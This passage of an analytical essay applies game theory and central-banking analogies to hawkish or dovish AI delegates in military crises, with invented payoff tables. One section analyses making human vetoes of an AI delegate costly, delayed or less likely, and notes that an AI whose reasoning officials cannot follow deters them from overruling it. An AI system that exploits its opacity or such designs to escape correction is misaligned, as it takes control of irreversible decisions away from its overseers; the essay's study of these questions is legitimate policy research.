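Fearon proved a general form of this result for many other patterns of uncertainty. In his model, one state makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights. A hawkish delegate whose demand is public puts A in the demanding state's position, even though B formally makes the offer. Fearon also showed that if the demanding state's war cost is low enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

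Once A's war cost reaches 40, demanding even one point more than 50 is not worth the risk, so the best demand is 50, which B always accepts.

| A's war cost | What A gets without a delegate | Best demand | Chance of war | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 50% | 60 |
| 20 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 52.5 |
| 30 | 20 | 55 | 12.5% | 50.6 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 0% | 50 |

A state that dreads war gains the most from a delegate, because B would otherwise exploit that dread. But its delegate should ask for less than the delegate of a state that is more willing to fight. At a war cost of 40, the delegate is still much more hawkish than its principal, which would accept 10 if it decided for itself.

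A hawkish delegate can secure most of the gain for A without risking war. When war costs A 20, a delegate that demands 50 raises A's share from 30 to 50. Raising the demand to 60 adds only 2.5 on average and brings a one-in-four chance of war. It would add nothing if war turned out to cost A 30 instead of 20. Better intelligence would help A more than a bolder demand, because if A could establish that war would cost B between 10 and 30, it could demand 60 without risking war.

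A cannot get this information just by asking, because B would claim a low war cost whatever the truth.

A fixed demand also goes out of date. Suppose A sets its delegate to demand 60, and B then rearms and would now win a war three times in five. B now fights unless war would cost it at least 20, so the chance of war doubles to one half and A's average result falls to 40. A would now do best to demand 50. Fixed rules in central banking have carried the same danger. Milton Friedman wanted the US constitution to fix the growth rate of the money supply. In his retrospective, Rogoff calls this a mistake, because Friedman did not foresee that changes in payment systems would make the demand for money very unstable.

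Developers could design an AI delegate to revise its demand as the military balance shifts. But B would then have a reason to manipulate whatever the system measures, for example by staging exercises that make its army look stronger. A fixed demand avoids this problem but cannot adapt to real shifts in the balance.

### Where a crisis differs from monetary policy

Workers and firms in Rogoff's model want only to predict inflation correctly, and they benefit when it falls. A strict banker therefore reduces inflation that was helping nobody. A hawkish delegate, by contrast, mostly transfers value from one side to the other. When A decides for itself, B keeps 70. Facing a delegate that demands 60, B averages 41.25, a loss of 28.75. A gains 22.5 of that, and war destroys the remaining 6.25. B therefore has good reason to resist by building up its forces, attacking before the delegate is in place,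 or appointing a hawk of its own.

Central banks also make small decisions often, and a bank that sets interest rates too high can cut them within weeks. Rogoff believes that central banks were too slow to set their usual rules aside in 2008 and that this made the recession deeper and longer, but economies can recover from a recession, while a war may be irreversible. The average of 52.5 is also a poor guide for a government that expects only one such crisis. That government must choose between a certain 50 and a gamble with a three-in-four chance of 60 and a one-in-four chance of a war worth 30. With even a moderate dislike of risk, it would take the 50. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a malfunction could start a war that nobody's preferences would have led to.

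Frequent decisions let a policymaker build a reputation, which can partly replace a formal commitment. In Barro and Gordon's example, a government that breaks its promise of low inflation loses the public's trust for one period. The lowest inflation it can credibly promise depends on how much it cares about that next period. If it chooses every year and discounts the future at 5 percent a year, it can credibly promise inflation of about 2 percent of the level under discretion. If it chooses only every twenty years, the figure is about 45 percent.

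Serious crises are often decades apart, so a state can rely less on its reputation and has more to gain from a delegate. But an AI delegate would also struggle to establish a reputation, because it might wait decades for its first real test, whereas a central banker can prove strict within a few years.

A final difference is that laws on appointment, dismissal, terms of office and lending to the government protect a central bank's independence and make it visible to everyone. When Rogoff first proposed the idea, referees objected that a government could remove this independence whenever it liked. Rogoff answers that the obstacles to interference can be enough to make independence meaningful. In later models, including one by Susanne Lohmann, the government can override the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so.

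Recent events in the United States support both sides of that argument. In January 2026 it became public that the Justice Department was investigating Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. Many saw the investigation as an attempt to install a chair who would lower interest rates. In June the Supreme Court held that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies at will, despite laws that require a cause. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, according to *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026). It let Lisa Cook, a governor whom President Trump had tried to fire, stay in office while the case continues. Cook would have been the first Federal Reserve official removed by a president since the bank's creation in 1913, according to *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (South China Morning Post, 2026).

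Warwick Business School's *Why central bank independence matters* is more pessimistic, arguing that central banks are unlikely to prevail against a government that opposes them. Walsh explains that in many developing countries the law is a poor guide to a central bank's actual independence, so researchers look instead at how often governors leave office. Yet Rogoff (2025), in *Discussion of "Lessons for the FOMC's Monetary Policy Strategy"*, still regards appointing "conservative" central bankers as the most robust arrangement, even as political pressure on them grows.

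A crisis delegate would probably have weaker protection than any of these banks, because governments keep the details of military systems secret and leaders usually have direct authority over their armed forces. Elected leaders could still set a delegate's demand publicly, by law, and leave the system to apply it, much as the British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target and lets the bank choose how to meet it. This would work only if a court were willing to stop a president from switching off a weapon system in the middle of a crisis, and a rival believed that the president would obey the court.

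## When a dovish delegate helps

The delegates so far have helped A by holding out for more than A would. A government can also choose a delegate that accepts less, but in the standing example this only makes A worse off. If the delegate accepts 20, B offers 20 instead of 30, and A is no safer, because an offer of 30 would also have kept the peace.

A dovish delegate doesn't help A in the game of chicken either. A averages a little under 39 without a delegate but gets 35 with one that always gives way, because B then holds out. In a model of bargaining and war by the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, no state gains by choosing a dove.

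In these cases B wants a larger share and settles for less only because it would rather not fight. B has less reason to hold back against a softer opponent. But a rival may also attack because it fears it is about to be attacked, and a softer opponent removes that reason.

### A rival that attacks out of fear

Suppose A and B would each gain from striking first if war is coming, and each must attack or wait without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented.

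| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3 each | A 0, B 2 |
| A attacks | A 2, B 0 | 1 each |

Both sides like peace best, since it brings 3 and even a successful surprise attack brings only 2. But waiting is risky. If p is B's estimate of the chance that A will attack, waiting brings B an average of 3(1 − p) and attacking brings 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p. B therefore waits only if 3 − 3p exceeds 2 − p, which means p must be below one half.

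If B thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A will attack, waiting is worth 1.2 to B and attacking is worth 1.4. B attacks, although it would have preferred peace. If A expects this, A attacks too, and each gets 1 instead of 3. If A instead hands the decision to a delegate that never attacks first, and B knows this, B waits and each gets 3.

Some rivals are aggressive for reasons other than fear. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström analysed a game in which each side has a private cost of attacking, and a few aggressive states can frighten many others. Suppose these costs are spread evenly, and that one state in four would attack even a rival that was sure to wait, one in four would never attack, and half would attack only out of fear. The state with the median cost has the payoffs in the table.

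Every state knows that at least a quarter of its possible rivals will attack, because that many are truly aggressive. This leads the most nervous of the fearful states to attack too, which raises the share to three in eight. As the share rises, a few more attack out of fear, and so on until half of all states attack. If A is the state in the middle, its delegate makes the following difference.

| A's delegate | Chance that B attacks | A's average result |
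|---|---|---|
| Always attacks | 75% | 1.25 |
| None | 50% | 1.50 |
| Never attacks first | 25% | 2.25 |

The dove reassures fearful rivals but doesn't stop aggressive ones from attacking. When an aggressive rival attacks, A gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by attacking too. If three in four rivals were aggressive, A would average only 0.75 with the dove and would do better with a delegate that attacked.

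A dovish delegate can also make possible a settlement that the advantage of striking first would otherwise rule out. In the earlier example, no split of 100 was stable because a surprise attack was worth 55 to either state. If A gives control of its forces to a delegate that never strikes first, only B needs 55 to keep the peace. A can give B 55 and keep 45, which is better than the 30 it would expect from a war in which both rush to attack.

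Fear also gives third parties a way to start a conflict. In December 2001 militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a hawkish extremist can set off such a spiral with only a public message, because each side then expects the other to become more aggressive. Even the most hawkish leaders would be better off without the extremist. A delegate that waits regardless of provocation would break the spiral, as long as the rival knew this. This would not work if the delegate waited only until its sensors reported a threat, because an extremist could try to create one.

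### When firmness provokes and when it deters

Whether A should choose a hawkish or a dovish delegate depends on how B's best choice changes as A becomes more aggressive. Aggression by A always hurts B, and B becomes more aggressive in response if A's aggression hurts it more when it holds back. In the fear example, an attack by A lowers B's payoff by 3 if B waits and by only 1 if B attacks, so B has more reason to attack when it expects A to attack. In the game of chicken, A's holding out lowers B's payoff by 15 if B gives way and by 35 if B holds out, so B has more reason to give way when it expects A to hold out.

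Economists worked out this rule for competing firms. In 1985 Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer called actions *strategic complements* if more of an action by one side makes the other want to do more of it, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes the other want to do less. Price cuts are usually complements, because a firm tends to cut its prices when a rival does. Output decisions are usually substitutes, because a firm tends to produce less when a rival produces more.

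In 1984, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed that a firm's best advance commitment depends on how its rivals will respond. An oversized factory that makes production cheap is useful if rivals will respond by shrinking. If they will respond by cutting prices, the firm may do better to stay small and look harmless, which Fudenberg and Tirole called the puppy-dog ploy. Appointing a dovish delegate is the equivalent in a crisis. Baliga and Sjöström's model applies the same rule to conflict, and they note that its hawkish action can be choosing a hawkish agent, as when Israeli voters choose between Likud and Kadima.

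Governments need to know what kind of crisis they are in before choosing a dove or a hawk. Baliga and Sjostrom (2020), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that in a simple bargaining game aggression provokes aggression when conflict does little damage and the side that moves first has a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression makes the rival retreat. So a dove would suit a contest over satellites or computer networks if conflict there does little damage and the first strike is decisive. A hawk would suit a dispute that could end in a ruinous war, although that war would ruin A as well if B misjudged the delegate.

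Evidence from actual conflicts is more mixed. Baliga and Sjöström summarise several studies of Israelis and Palestinians. Terrorism raised support for Likud, the more hawkish party, and Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence. Israeli violence either had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. There was also more terrorism when the left-wing Labor party governed. If these findings are right, the two sides responded differently to force, so the best delegate for one may not be the best for the other.

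Misdiagnosing a crisis can do harm in either direction. In crises where firmness makes the other side back down, a visible peace movement in A makes B bolder and leads A's leader to back down. Baliga and Sjöström give the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as an example of such a movement, and in their model A's leader would ban such rallies if possible. A dovish delegate would do the same harm in that kind of crisis, and the harm would last longer.

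### Firm on one line, accommodating elsewhere

A delegate can be more hawkish about some things than others. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person can expect to be safe after stopping.

Malis (2024), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, puts this in a formula. Count the cost of a war to the rival as 1. The rival will provoke a crisis only if what it hopes to gain is worth more than

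Pr(A fights if provoked) − Pr(A fights if not provoked)

A delegate can deter more rivals while fighting less often, both when provoked and when not. One that fights 90 percent of the time when provoked and 60 percent of the time when not deters only rivals that value the gain at less than 0.3. One that fights 50 percent of the time when provoked and never otherwise deters rivals that value it at up to 0.5.

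A mixed disposition could therefore suit both kinds of crisis. A's delegate could refuse any share below 50, never strike first and always strike back. The willingness to strike back also makes peace more stable in the fear example. Suppose certain retaliation cuts B's payoff from a surprise attack from 2 to 1. Attacking is then worth 1 to B whatever A does, so B waits as long as it thinks the chance that A will attack is below two-thirds. Without retaliation, that threshold was one half. The higher threshold matters because B may never be entirely sure that the delegate is in charge.

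This mixture is easier to build into an AI system than to find in a person. A rival will probably expect a general known for boldness over territory to be bold about surprise attacks too, whereas developers can write separate rules for each. But a rival that knows exactly where the delegate will fight can take everything short of that line, much as opponents in a simulated crisis exploited an AI model whose restraint had become predictable. A vaguer line would discourage this, but it would also leave the rival less certain that complying was safe.

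### Hawks who make peace

A well-known argument suggests that a state seeking peace should appoint a hawk. Its standard example is Richard Nixon, an established anti-communist who went to China in 1972. Cukierman and Tommasi (1995), in *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, argue that such reversals happen because voters cannot fully judge where a policy will lead, so they learn something from who proposes it.

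Suppose, with invented numbers, that reconciling with a rival is wise half the time. A dove proposes it every time it is wise and 80 percent of the time when it is unwise. A hawk proposes it 60 percent of the time when it is wise and 10 percent when it is unwise. Voters should then put the chance that a proposal to reconcile is wise at 56 percent if it comes from the dove and 86 percent if it comes from the hawk.

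Hawks may also have more to gain at home. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz noted in 2005 that diplomacy moves the leader of a hawkish party towards the centre, which may attract votes. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the idea in survey experiments and found that hawks are better placed than doves to begin a reconciliation. As Malis describes the results, the public disapproved much more when a dove sought a conciliatory policy towards an adversary than when a hawk did. People mostly saw the hawk as a moderate and the dove as an extreme pacifist.

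This advantage may depend on elections. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that doves are the likelier peacemakers in autocracies, where leaders have little need to convince voters. Ronald Reagan's hawkish reputation helped win American support for agreements with the Soviet Union, while Mikhail Gorbachev's dovishness made him an appealing partner for Reagan. Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat played similar roles when Israel and Egypt made peace in the late 1970s. Foreign leaders seem to understand the difference, as when Mao Zedong told Nixon that he "preferred rightists", who could do what the left only talked about. Goldfien studied two successes, both pairing an elected hawk with an unelected dove, so these cases don't show how often other pairings fail.

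The argument about information applies to AI better than the one about votes. If a system known to be hawkish recommended a settlement, leaders and voters would have good reason to think the settlement wise, just as they would if a hawkish politician recommended it. But the system, unlike a politician, would gain nothing by moving to the political centre. Goldfien adds that a hawk's word carries special weight only with people who know less than the hawk, so it should matter less to the well-informed elites around a dictator. Officials who see the same intelligence as the system and can follow its reasoning would likewise have less need to rely on its reputation.

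A dovish delegate with the final say could settle a crisis without having to persuade anyone. The government would still have to persuade voters to accept a dovish system beforehand, and an opposition party could campaign on switching it off.

### Hawkish and dovish appointees

Appointed ministers are the closest human parallel to a delegate with a chosen slant. In Malis's model, a leader picks an adviser while a foreign government considers whether to provoke a crisis. The leader may ignore the adviser. A hawkish adviser can still deter the foreign government if the adviser knows sufficiently more than the leader about when fighting is worthwhile, because the leader then does better to follow slanted advice than to rely on personal judgement.

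In the model, a leader should follow a hawkish adviser only if its bias is limited. Suppose fighting is right in half of all crises, and the adviser always recommends war in those but also in some of the others. A leader whose own judgement is right 60 percent of the time should follow this advice as long as the adviser wrongly recommends war in no more than two-thirds of the other crises. For a leader who is right 80 percent of the time, the limit is one-quarter. At these limits, the first leader fights in 83 percent of crises and the second in about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent under an unbiased adviser. The additional fights provide the additional deterrence, but the leader would have avoided all of them with accurate advice.

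A rival can discount an AI adviser because leaders are free to ignore it, but has less reason to do so if the system assesses crises much better than the leaders do. Leaders then have good reason to follow its advice even when they know it is biased, and the rival can work this out. The better the system's judgement, the more hawkish its developers could make it before leaders stopped following its advice.

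Appointees can also put pressure on a leader by threatening to object in public. The US defence secretary James Mattis resigned when President Trump decided to withdraw American troops from Syria. In the model, voters can learn from such a protest because an adviser gives up more by leaving a leader who listens than one who does not. An AI system gives up nothing by objecting, so voters could learn less from its protest. A law requiring the government to publish the system's advice afterwards might have some of the same effect.

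Malis finds that no leader in the model gains by appointing a dovish adviser, whether the leader's party is hawkish or dovish. Defence minister appointments in 58 countries between 1963 and 2021 loosely fit this result. Leaders from dovish parties had a defence minister from a hawkish party in 24 percent of their years in office, while leaders from hawkish parties had one from a dovish party in 9 percent. In the United States, Democratic presidents have had a Republican defence secretary for nearly half of their years in office since 1947, and no Republican president has appointed a Democrat. These patterns could have other causes, such as the bargaining that forms coalition governments.

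The case against dovish appointees also depends on the kind of crisis Malis chose, in which the rival is tempted to take something but is deterred by the prospect of a fight. Malis acknowledges that other foreign policy problems are structured differently, and the fear example is one of them. Even against an ambitious rival, the best disposition depends on the delegate's job. Malis cites work by David Lindsey in which leaders do better with dovish ambassadors, because an ambassador's task is to communicate with the foreign government rather than advise the leader at home. A state might therefore want a dovish AI system to carry its messages to a rival and a firmer one to advise its own leaders.

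## What a human veto does to the commitment

Few governments would let an AI start a war without keeping some way to stop it. But a veto that lets A's officials block the delegate's mistakes also lets them back out of a war A had threatened, which weakens the threat.

### What a veto must cost

In the running example, war is worth 30 to A, and A knows that B will give up as much as 70 to avoid war. Suppose A installs a delegate that demands 70, but A's officials can overrule it and take whatever B has offered. They lose z by doing so, measured in the same units as the prize.

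If B offers x and the delegate refuses, officials get a war worth 30 if they do nothing and x − z if they veto the refusal. They therefore use the veto whenever x is more than 30 + z. B can work this out, so a demand holds only if it is no higher than 30 + z.

| Cost of a veto (z) | Highest demand that holds | A's result with that demand | A's result with a demand of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
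| 20 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If officials can veto the delegate's decision at no loss to A, the whole gain from delegation disappears. A veto that lowers A's payoff by 20 preserves half the gain, but only if A sets the demand at 50. If the delegate demands 70, B offers 50 (or slightly more), the officials veto the war and accept, and A is left with 30 after the loss from the veto. B gives up 50 in either case, so A ends up 20 worse off by demanding 70. The veto prevents a war, but A does no better than if it had fought.

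The more destructive a war would be, the larger the penalty for using the veto must be. If war would leave A with −100 instead of 30, officials would overrule the AI's refusal of an offer of 50 unless the penalty for doing so were at least 150. It is hard to see what penalty could be that large, so a nuclear threat stays hard to believe even when leaders delegate it to a machine they can overrule.

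The same cost discourages officials from correcting errors. Suppose a veto costs 20 and B offers the 50 that the delegate demands, but faulty sensor data lead the delegate to attack anyway. Officials who stop the attack end up with 50 − 20 = 30, the same as they would get from the war. They gain nothing by stopping it, just as they would gain nothing by stopping a war the delegate was meant to threaten. This is true of any demand that holds, because such a demand is at most 30 + z, which leaves officials with at most 30 after subtracting the veto cost z.

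A could try to penalize a veto only when B has not met the demand. Someone, perhaps a court or an allied government, would have to certify whether B had met it. Officials facing a war over an offer of 49 would press hard for certification that B had, so the certifier would have to be as difficult to overrule as the delegate.

A veto also doesn't help much when A is unsure how willing B is to fight. In the earlier example, where B's war cost could be anything from 0 to 40, the best demand was 60 and led to war one time in four. Officials can't use the veto to settle for 50 in only those cases, because if they would accept 50, a B that would have conceded 60 can offer 50 too.

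### A central banker whom the government can overrule

In 1992 Susanne Lohmann analysed this problem for central banks by letting the government override Rogoff's strict banker if it accepted a fixed penalty. The banker would rather compromise than be overridden, because after an override the government would choose its own preferred inflation rate.

The earlier model of inflation can show the effect. Suppose the banker cares only about inflation. A shock cuts output by 3 points one time in ten, raises it by 3 points one time in ten, and otherwise doesn't occur. An override adds 2 to the government's loss. In ordinary times the government would like some inflation, but not enough to justify an override, so the banker keeps inflation at zero. After the bad shock the government would want inflation of about 2 points. The banker raises it to about 1 point, which is just enough to keep the government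 from overriding.

| Who sets inflation | Expected inflation | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The government | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| A banker nobody can override | 0 | 2.8 |
| A banker the government can override at a cost of 2 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

The override improves the result even though the government never uses it. Lohmann's government does best with a banker who is only moderately strict and a limited penalty for using the override. *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique* (Geraats, 2005) analyzes a similar model and finds that the mere possibility of an override raises average inflation. Geraats notes that overrides could actually happen if the banker were unsure what the government wanted.

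A crisis delegate could lower its demand in the same way. Suppose a veto reduces A's payoff by 20, the delegate demands 50, and a third country then joins B's side, so that war is now worth −10 to A. Officials would accept any offer above 10. If the demand stays at 50, B offers 10, the officials overrule the delegate, and A is left with −10 after subtracting 20 for the veto. If A's developers had designed the delegate to reduce its demand to 10 in this case, it would accept B's offer and A would keep the 10. The delegate would need to estimate accurately how bad the officials think a war would be, or they would overrule it.

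Geraats also found that a government intervenes less when it cannot see all the shocks to which the central bank is responding, because it cannot tell whether an unwelcome decision reflects the bank's preferences or its information. Geraats's example is the "monetary veil" that Paul Volcker, then chair of the Federal Reserve, introduced in October 1979, which helped keep Congress from interfering during a painful fight against inflation.

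An AI system whose reasoning its own officials cannot follow would have the same advantage. Suppose the delegate demands 60, a veto lowers A's payoff by 20, and B offers 55. Officials who knew exactly why the delegate refused would overrule it, since A would get 35 after the veto and only 30 from fighting. If they instead think there is a one-in-four chance that it refused because it had evidence that B would break the agreement and leave A with only 20, the settlement is worth about 46 on average, or 26 after the veto, so they let the delegate fight. This makes the threat more credible, provided B still knows what the delegate demands. But officials would find it equally hard to recognise a refusal that came from a fault.

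### Ways to make a veto costly

A government could make the veto less attractive by delaying it, so that an order to stop took effect only after several hours. If A lost 2 for each hour of fighting, a ten-hour delay would support a demand of 50. B might also withdraw its offer once the shooting had begun, which would make the veto even less attractive. This is the most dangerous option in an accident, because the fighting would continue for ten hours after everyone knew it was a mistake.

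A second key, meaning a rule that two people must agree to stop the system, adds little to the commitment if both want the same thing. It matters when the second person is more willing to fight than the first, and so serves as another hawkish delegate. *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino, 2008) cites two studies that found something similar in government generally, where delegation strengthens commitments when several people with different preferences must agree to undo it.

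A required vote in the legislature would take time and expose leaders to a public defeat. A required public explanation would damage their standing, like the broken oath in the earlier example, with the advantage that most of the harm would fall on the leaders themselves. But both deterrents depend on the public mood. If voters were relieved to avoid a war, leaders might gain from the veto, and B could make a veto more likely by courting A's public before making an offer.

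In Perino's model, governments can commit through administrative procedures, ordinary laws or constitutional amendments, and Perino assumes that undoing a commitment costs as much as making it. Under that assumption, a government that wants a veto to cost 40 would have to spend 40 at the start, the most it could gain from a single crisis.

If officials can easily veto the delegate's decisions, A cannot compensate by choosing a more hawkish delegate. By contrast, in Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, a central bank with half the independence can achieve the same result if its extra dislike of inflation is twice as great. That works because policy in their model is a weighted average of what the bank and the government want. Officials with a veto instead either let the refusal stand or accept B's offer, so any hawkishness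 beyond 30 + z does not help A.

An AI adviser might come closer to their model if leaders tended to settle somewhere between its advice and their own view. To move A from 30 to 50, an adviser with half the influence over the decision would have to recommend holding out for 70. With a quarter of the influence, it would have to recommend 110, which is more than the whole prize.

### Whether delegation only moves the problem

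If B doubts that A's leaders would refuse an offer of 40, it can also doubt that they would leave in place a system that refuses it. Bennett McCallum raised this objection about central banks in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). A government tempted to cause inflation is equally tempted to change its contract with the central bank, so such contracts "merely relocate" the problem. The veto arithmetic supports the objection when the veto is free, because A then gets 30 whatever the delegate demands.

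Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, examines what happens when changing the arrangement has a cost. Rotondi (2000), in a paper of the same title, sets out the model step by step. The government announces how heavily it will fine the central banker for inflation. After the public forms its expectations, the government can change the fine, at a cost that grows with the square of the change.

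In the earlier example, a government without a central banker ended up with inflation of 1 point and a loss of 2. If the government weighs the cost of changing the fine as heavily as inflation, it announces a fine of 1.2 and then cuts it to 0.8. The public expects the cut. Inflation is 0.2 and the loss is 1.2, still above the loss of 1 that a government able to keep its word would achieve. Inflation falls to zero only if the cost of changing the fine has infinite weight. Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, reaches a similar conclusion in two other popular models.

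Jensen also found that delegation can undermine a government's reputation. In the same example, a government acting alone could keep inflation at zero as long as it valued the next period at least half as much as the present one. After delegating, it would have to value the next period at least five-sixths as much. Losing its reputation hurts a government less when the central banker is still holding inflation down, so it has less reason to protect it. A state with a hawkish delegate might likewise take less care to keep its own word, although this matters less if its crises are decades apart.

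These results depend partly on the kind of cost Jensen assumed, which matters for the design of a veto. Suppose officials can lower the delegate's demand from 50 by any amount, at a cost that grows with the square of the reduction and reaches 20 at a demand of 30. B now offers about 37.6. Accepting costs officials about 7.6, which leaves A with 30 again. A fixed cost of 20 for a change of any size would have upheld the demand of 50. If small changes cost almost nothing, A gains nothing, however much large ones cost. McCallum's objection therefore applies fully to an AI system whose settings officials can adjust a little at a time through routine software updates.

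Defenders of delegation have replies to this. Rotondi quotes Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, who answer that changing the institution needs to be costly only for as long as existing wage contracts last. The equivalent period in a crisis may be a few weeks, and many laws take longer than that to repeal. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, argue that political institutions can make such changes slow, unprofitable or impossible. They think Western democracies can delegate credibly, and cite the European Central Bank as an example. But that bank answers to many governments, while a military system usually answers to one. An autocrat with no legislature or court to get past would find it even harder to make a veto costly.

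Rotondi replies that a far-sighted central banker will want a reputation for low inflation, which reduces the government's temptation to interfere. This effect is weakest for an AI system, because it has no career to protect.

Perino concedes part of the objection. If the best policy is known in advance, delegation adds nothing, because the government could attach the same penalty to breaking the policy itself. A law against accepting less than 50 would help A as much as a delegate that demands 50. Delegation is better when the right choice depends on events that nobody can write into a law. In Perino's example, a government promises to pay a firm for completing a project of uncertain value. A bureaucrat can pay less when the project turns out to be poor, while the firm still trusts the promise for good ones. This makes commitment more attractive, so the government invests more in it. By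 this argument, an AI delegate is worth having only if it responds sensibly to circumstances, because a law could apply a fixed number just as well.

### Whether officials would use the veto

The analysis so far assumes that officials always notice what the delegate is doing and weigh the costs correctly. Real officials may trust a system too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries, all university-educated and aged 25 or under. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

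Kahn and colleagues measured the two errors in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. In only the trials where the advice was wrong, the figures were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for age, sex and experience with AI. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Cadets were also more likely to change their answer when told that the source had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to civilians.

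Training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but the comparison cannot establish this because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were already more accurate in the practice rounds (77 percent versus 52 percent). None of the participants had to make a decision about war.

The high rate of rejection may not mean that officials would readily overrule a machine, because participants who did nothing kept their own answer, while officials who do nothing under a veto get the machine's. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. Their design also could not measure failures to act, the errors that matter most for a veto. They cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, so an official may expect more blame for stopping a justified response than for letting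 a mistaken one go ahead.

A reliable system may get less scrutiny than an erratic one. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Distrusting a system can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

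Speed and procedure also affect whether anyone uses a veto. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used an AI-enabled system, Maven, to give senior commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days. Faster information could give officials more time to think, but not if attacks speed up as well. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could also instruct personnel to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants. A government that wanted others to believe its threats would have a reason to write such procedures, because they would make a veto less likely.

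Officials who often fail to act make a threat credible even if using the veto carries no penalty. Suppose the delegate demands 50 and B considers offering 30. If officials veto the war, B keeps 70, and if they don't, war gives B 30. When officials fail to act with probability q, B expects 70 − 40q from offering 30 and 50 from meeting the demand, so B meets the demand once q reaches one half. A veto with no penalty supports a demand of up to 30 + 40q, so a one-half chance that officials fail to act adds as much to A's credibility as a penalty of 20 for using the veto.

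Officials who fail to act half the time also let through half of the delegate's mistakes. Suppose there is a small chance that the delegate attacks even though B has met its demand, and that the resulting war would spread and A would lose 1,000. With these officials, A gains 20 from the higher demand. A 4 percent chance of a mistaken attack cancels that gain, because half of these attacks go ahead and the average loss is 20. If officials never act, A can demand 70 and gain 40, but every mistaken attack goes ahead and the average loss is also 40. Less attentive officials would increase the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so the delegate would be worth having only if the chance of error were below 4 percent.

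## Whether the rival can see the disposition

In most of the examples so far, B has known what A's delegate would accept. A hawkish disposition doesn't deter B if it is secret. B still offers 30, and the delegate responds by going to war. This is why it is puzzling that the Soviet Union kept quiet about Perimeter, its system for retaliating if an attack had killed the leadership.

Announcing the delegate does not solve the problem, because A could announce one without installing it. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment in which one player could let a third party decide how to share a sum of money. The player receiving the offer could reject it but could not check who had made it. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves but claimed to have delegated it. A government that wanted its rival to think a machine was in charge would be similarly tempted to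 lie.

### Secret contracts

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that a contract hidden from outsiders cannot commit anyone if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract would overcome the usual difficulties of getting an agent to do what the principal wants, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort.

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) explains why secret delegation adds no new Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. B cannot see the contract, so its behaviour cannot depend on what the contract contains. A's best contract therefore makes the agent answer B's behaviour exactly as A would want. B expects this and acts as if it were facing A in person. If a game has only one Nash equilibrium, delegating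 in secret does not change the equilibrium outcome.

Katz thought the two conditions usually fail. A principal may include terms in a contract purely to motivate the agent or to share risk, and these can commit the agent as a side effect. If everyone knows that an air-defence system is useless unless it fires within seconds, B can expect A's system to fire quickly even without having inspected it, because A had an ordinary reason to build it that way.

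Koçkesen and Ok found a further exception in games where the players move in turn. In their example, a proposer can offer a low split, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high split, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder playing in person accepts $1, so the proposer offers the low split.

Now suppose the responder can hire an agent for less than $4 in total. A tough contract pays the agent for refusing the low split or accepting the high one, and a weak contract pays the agent for accepting either. The proposer can see that there is an agent but not which contract it has. A weak contract would waste money, since the responder could have had the $1 without an agent. A proposer who realizes this will conclude that the contract is tough and offer the high split. The proposer doesn't need to be certain, because the high split brings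 the proposer $1 from either agent, while the low split brings $5 from a weak agent and nothing from a tough one. The high split is therefore better on average as long as the chance of a weak contract is below one in five.

Koçkesen and Ok proved that, in a large class of games, hiring an agent works as a commitment even when the rival cannot see the agent's contract, if agents are cheap enough. The result requires the rival to treat an unexpected agent as a deliberate choice, not a mistake. Otherwise there is also an equilibrium in which nobody hires an agent, because the rival would assume that any agent was weak.

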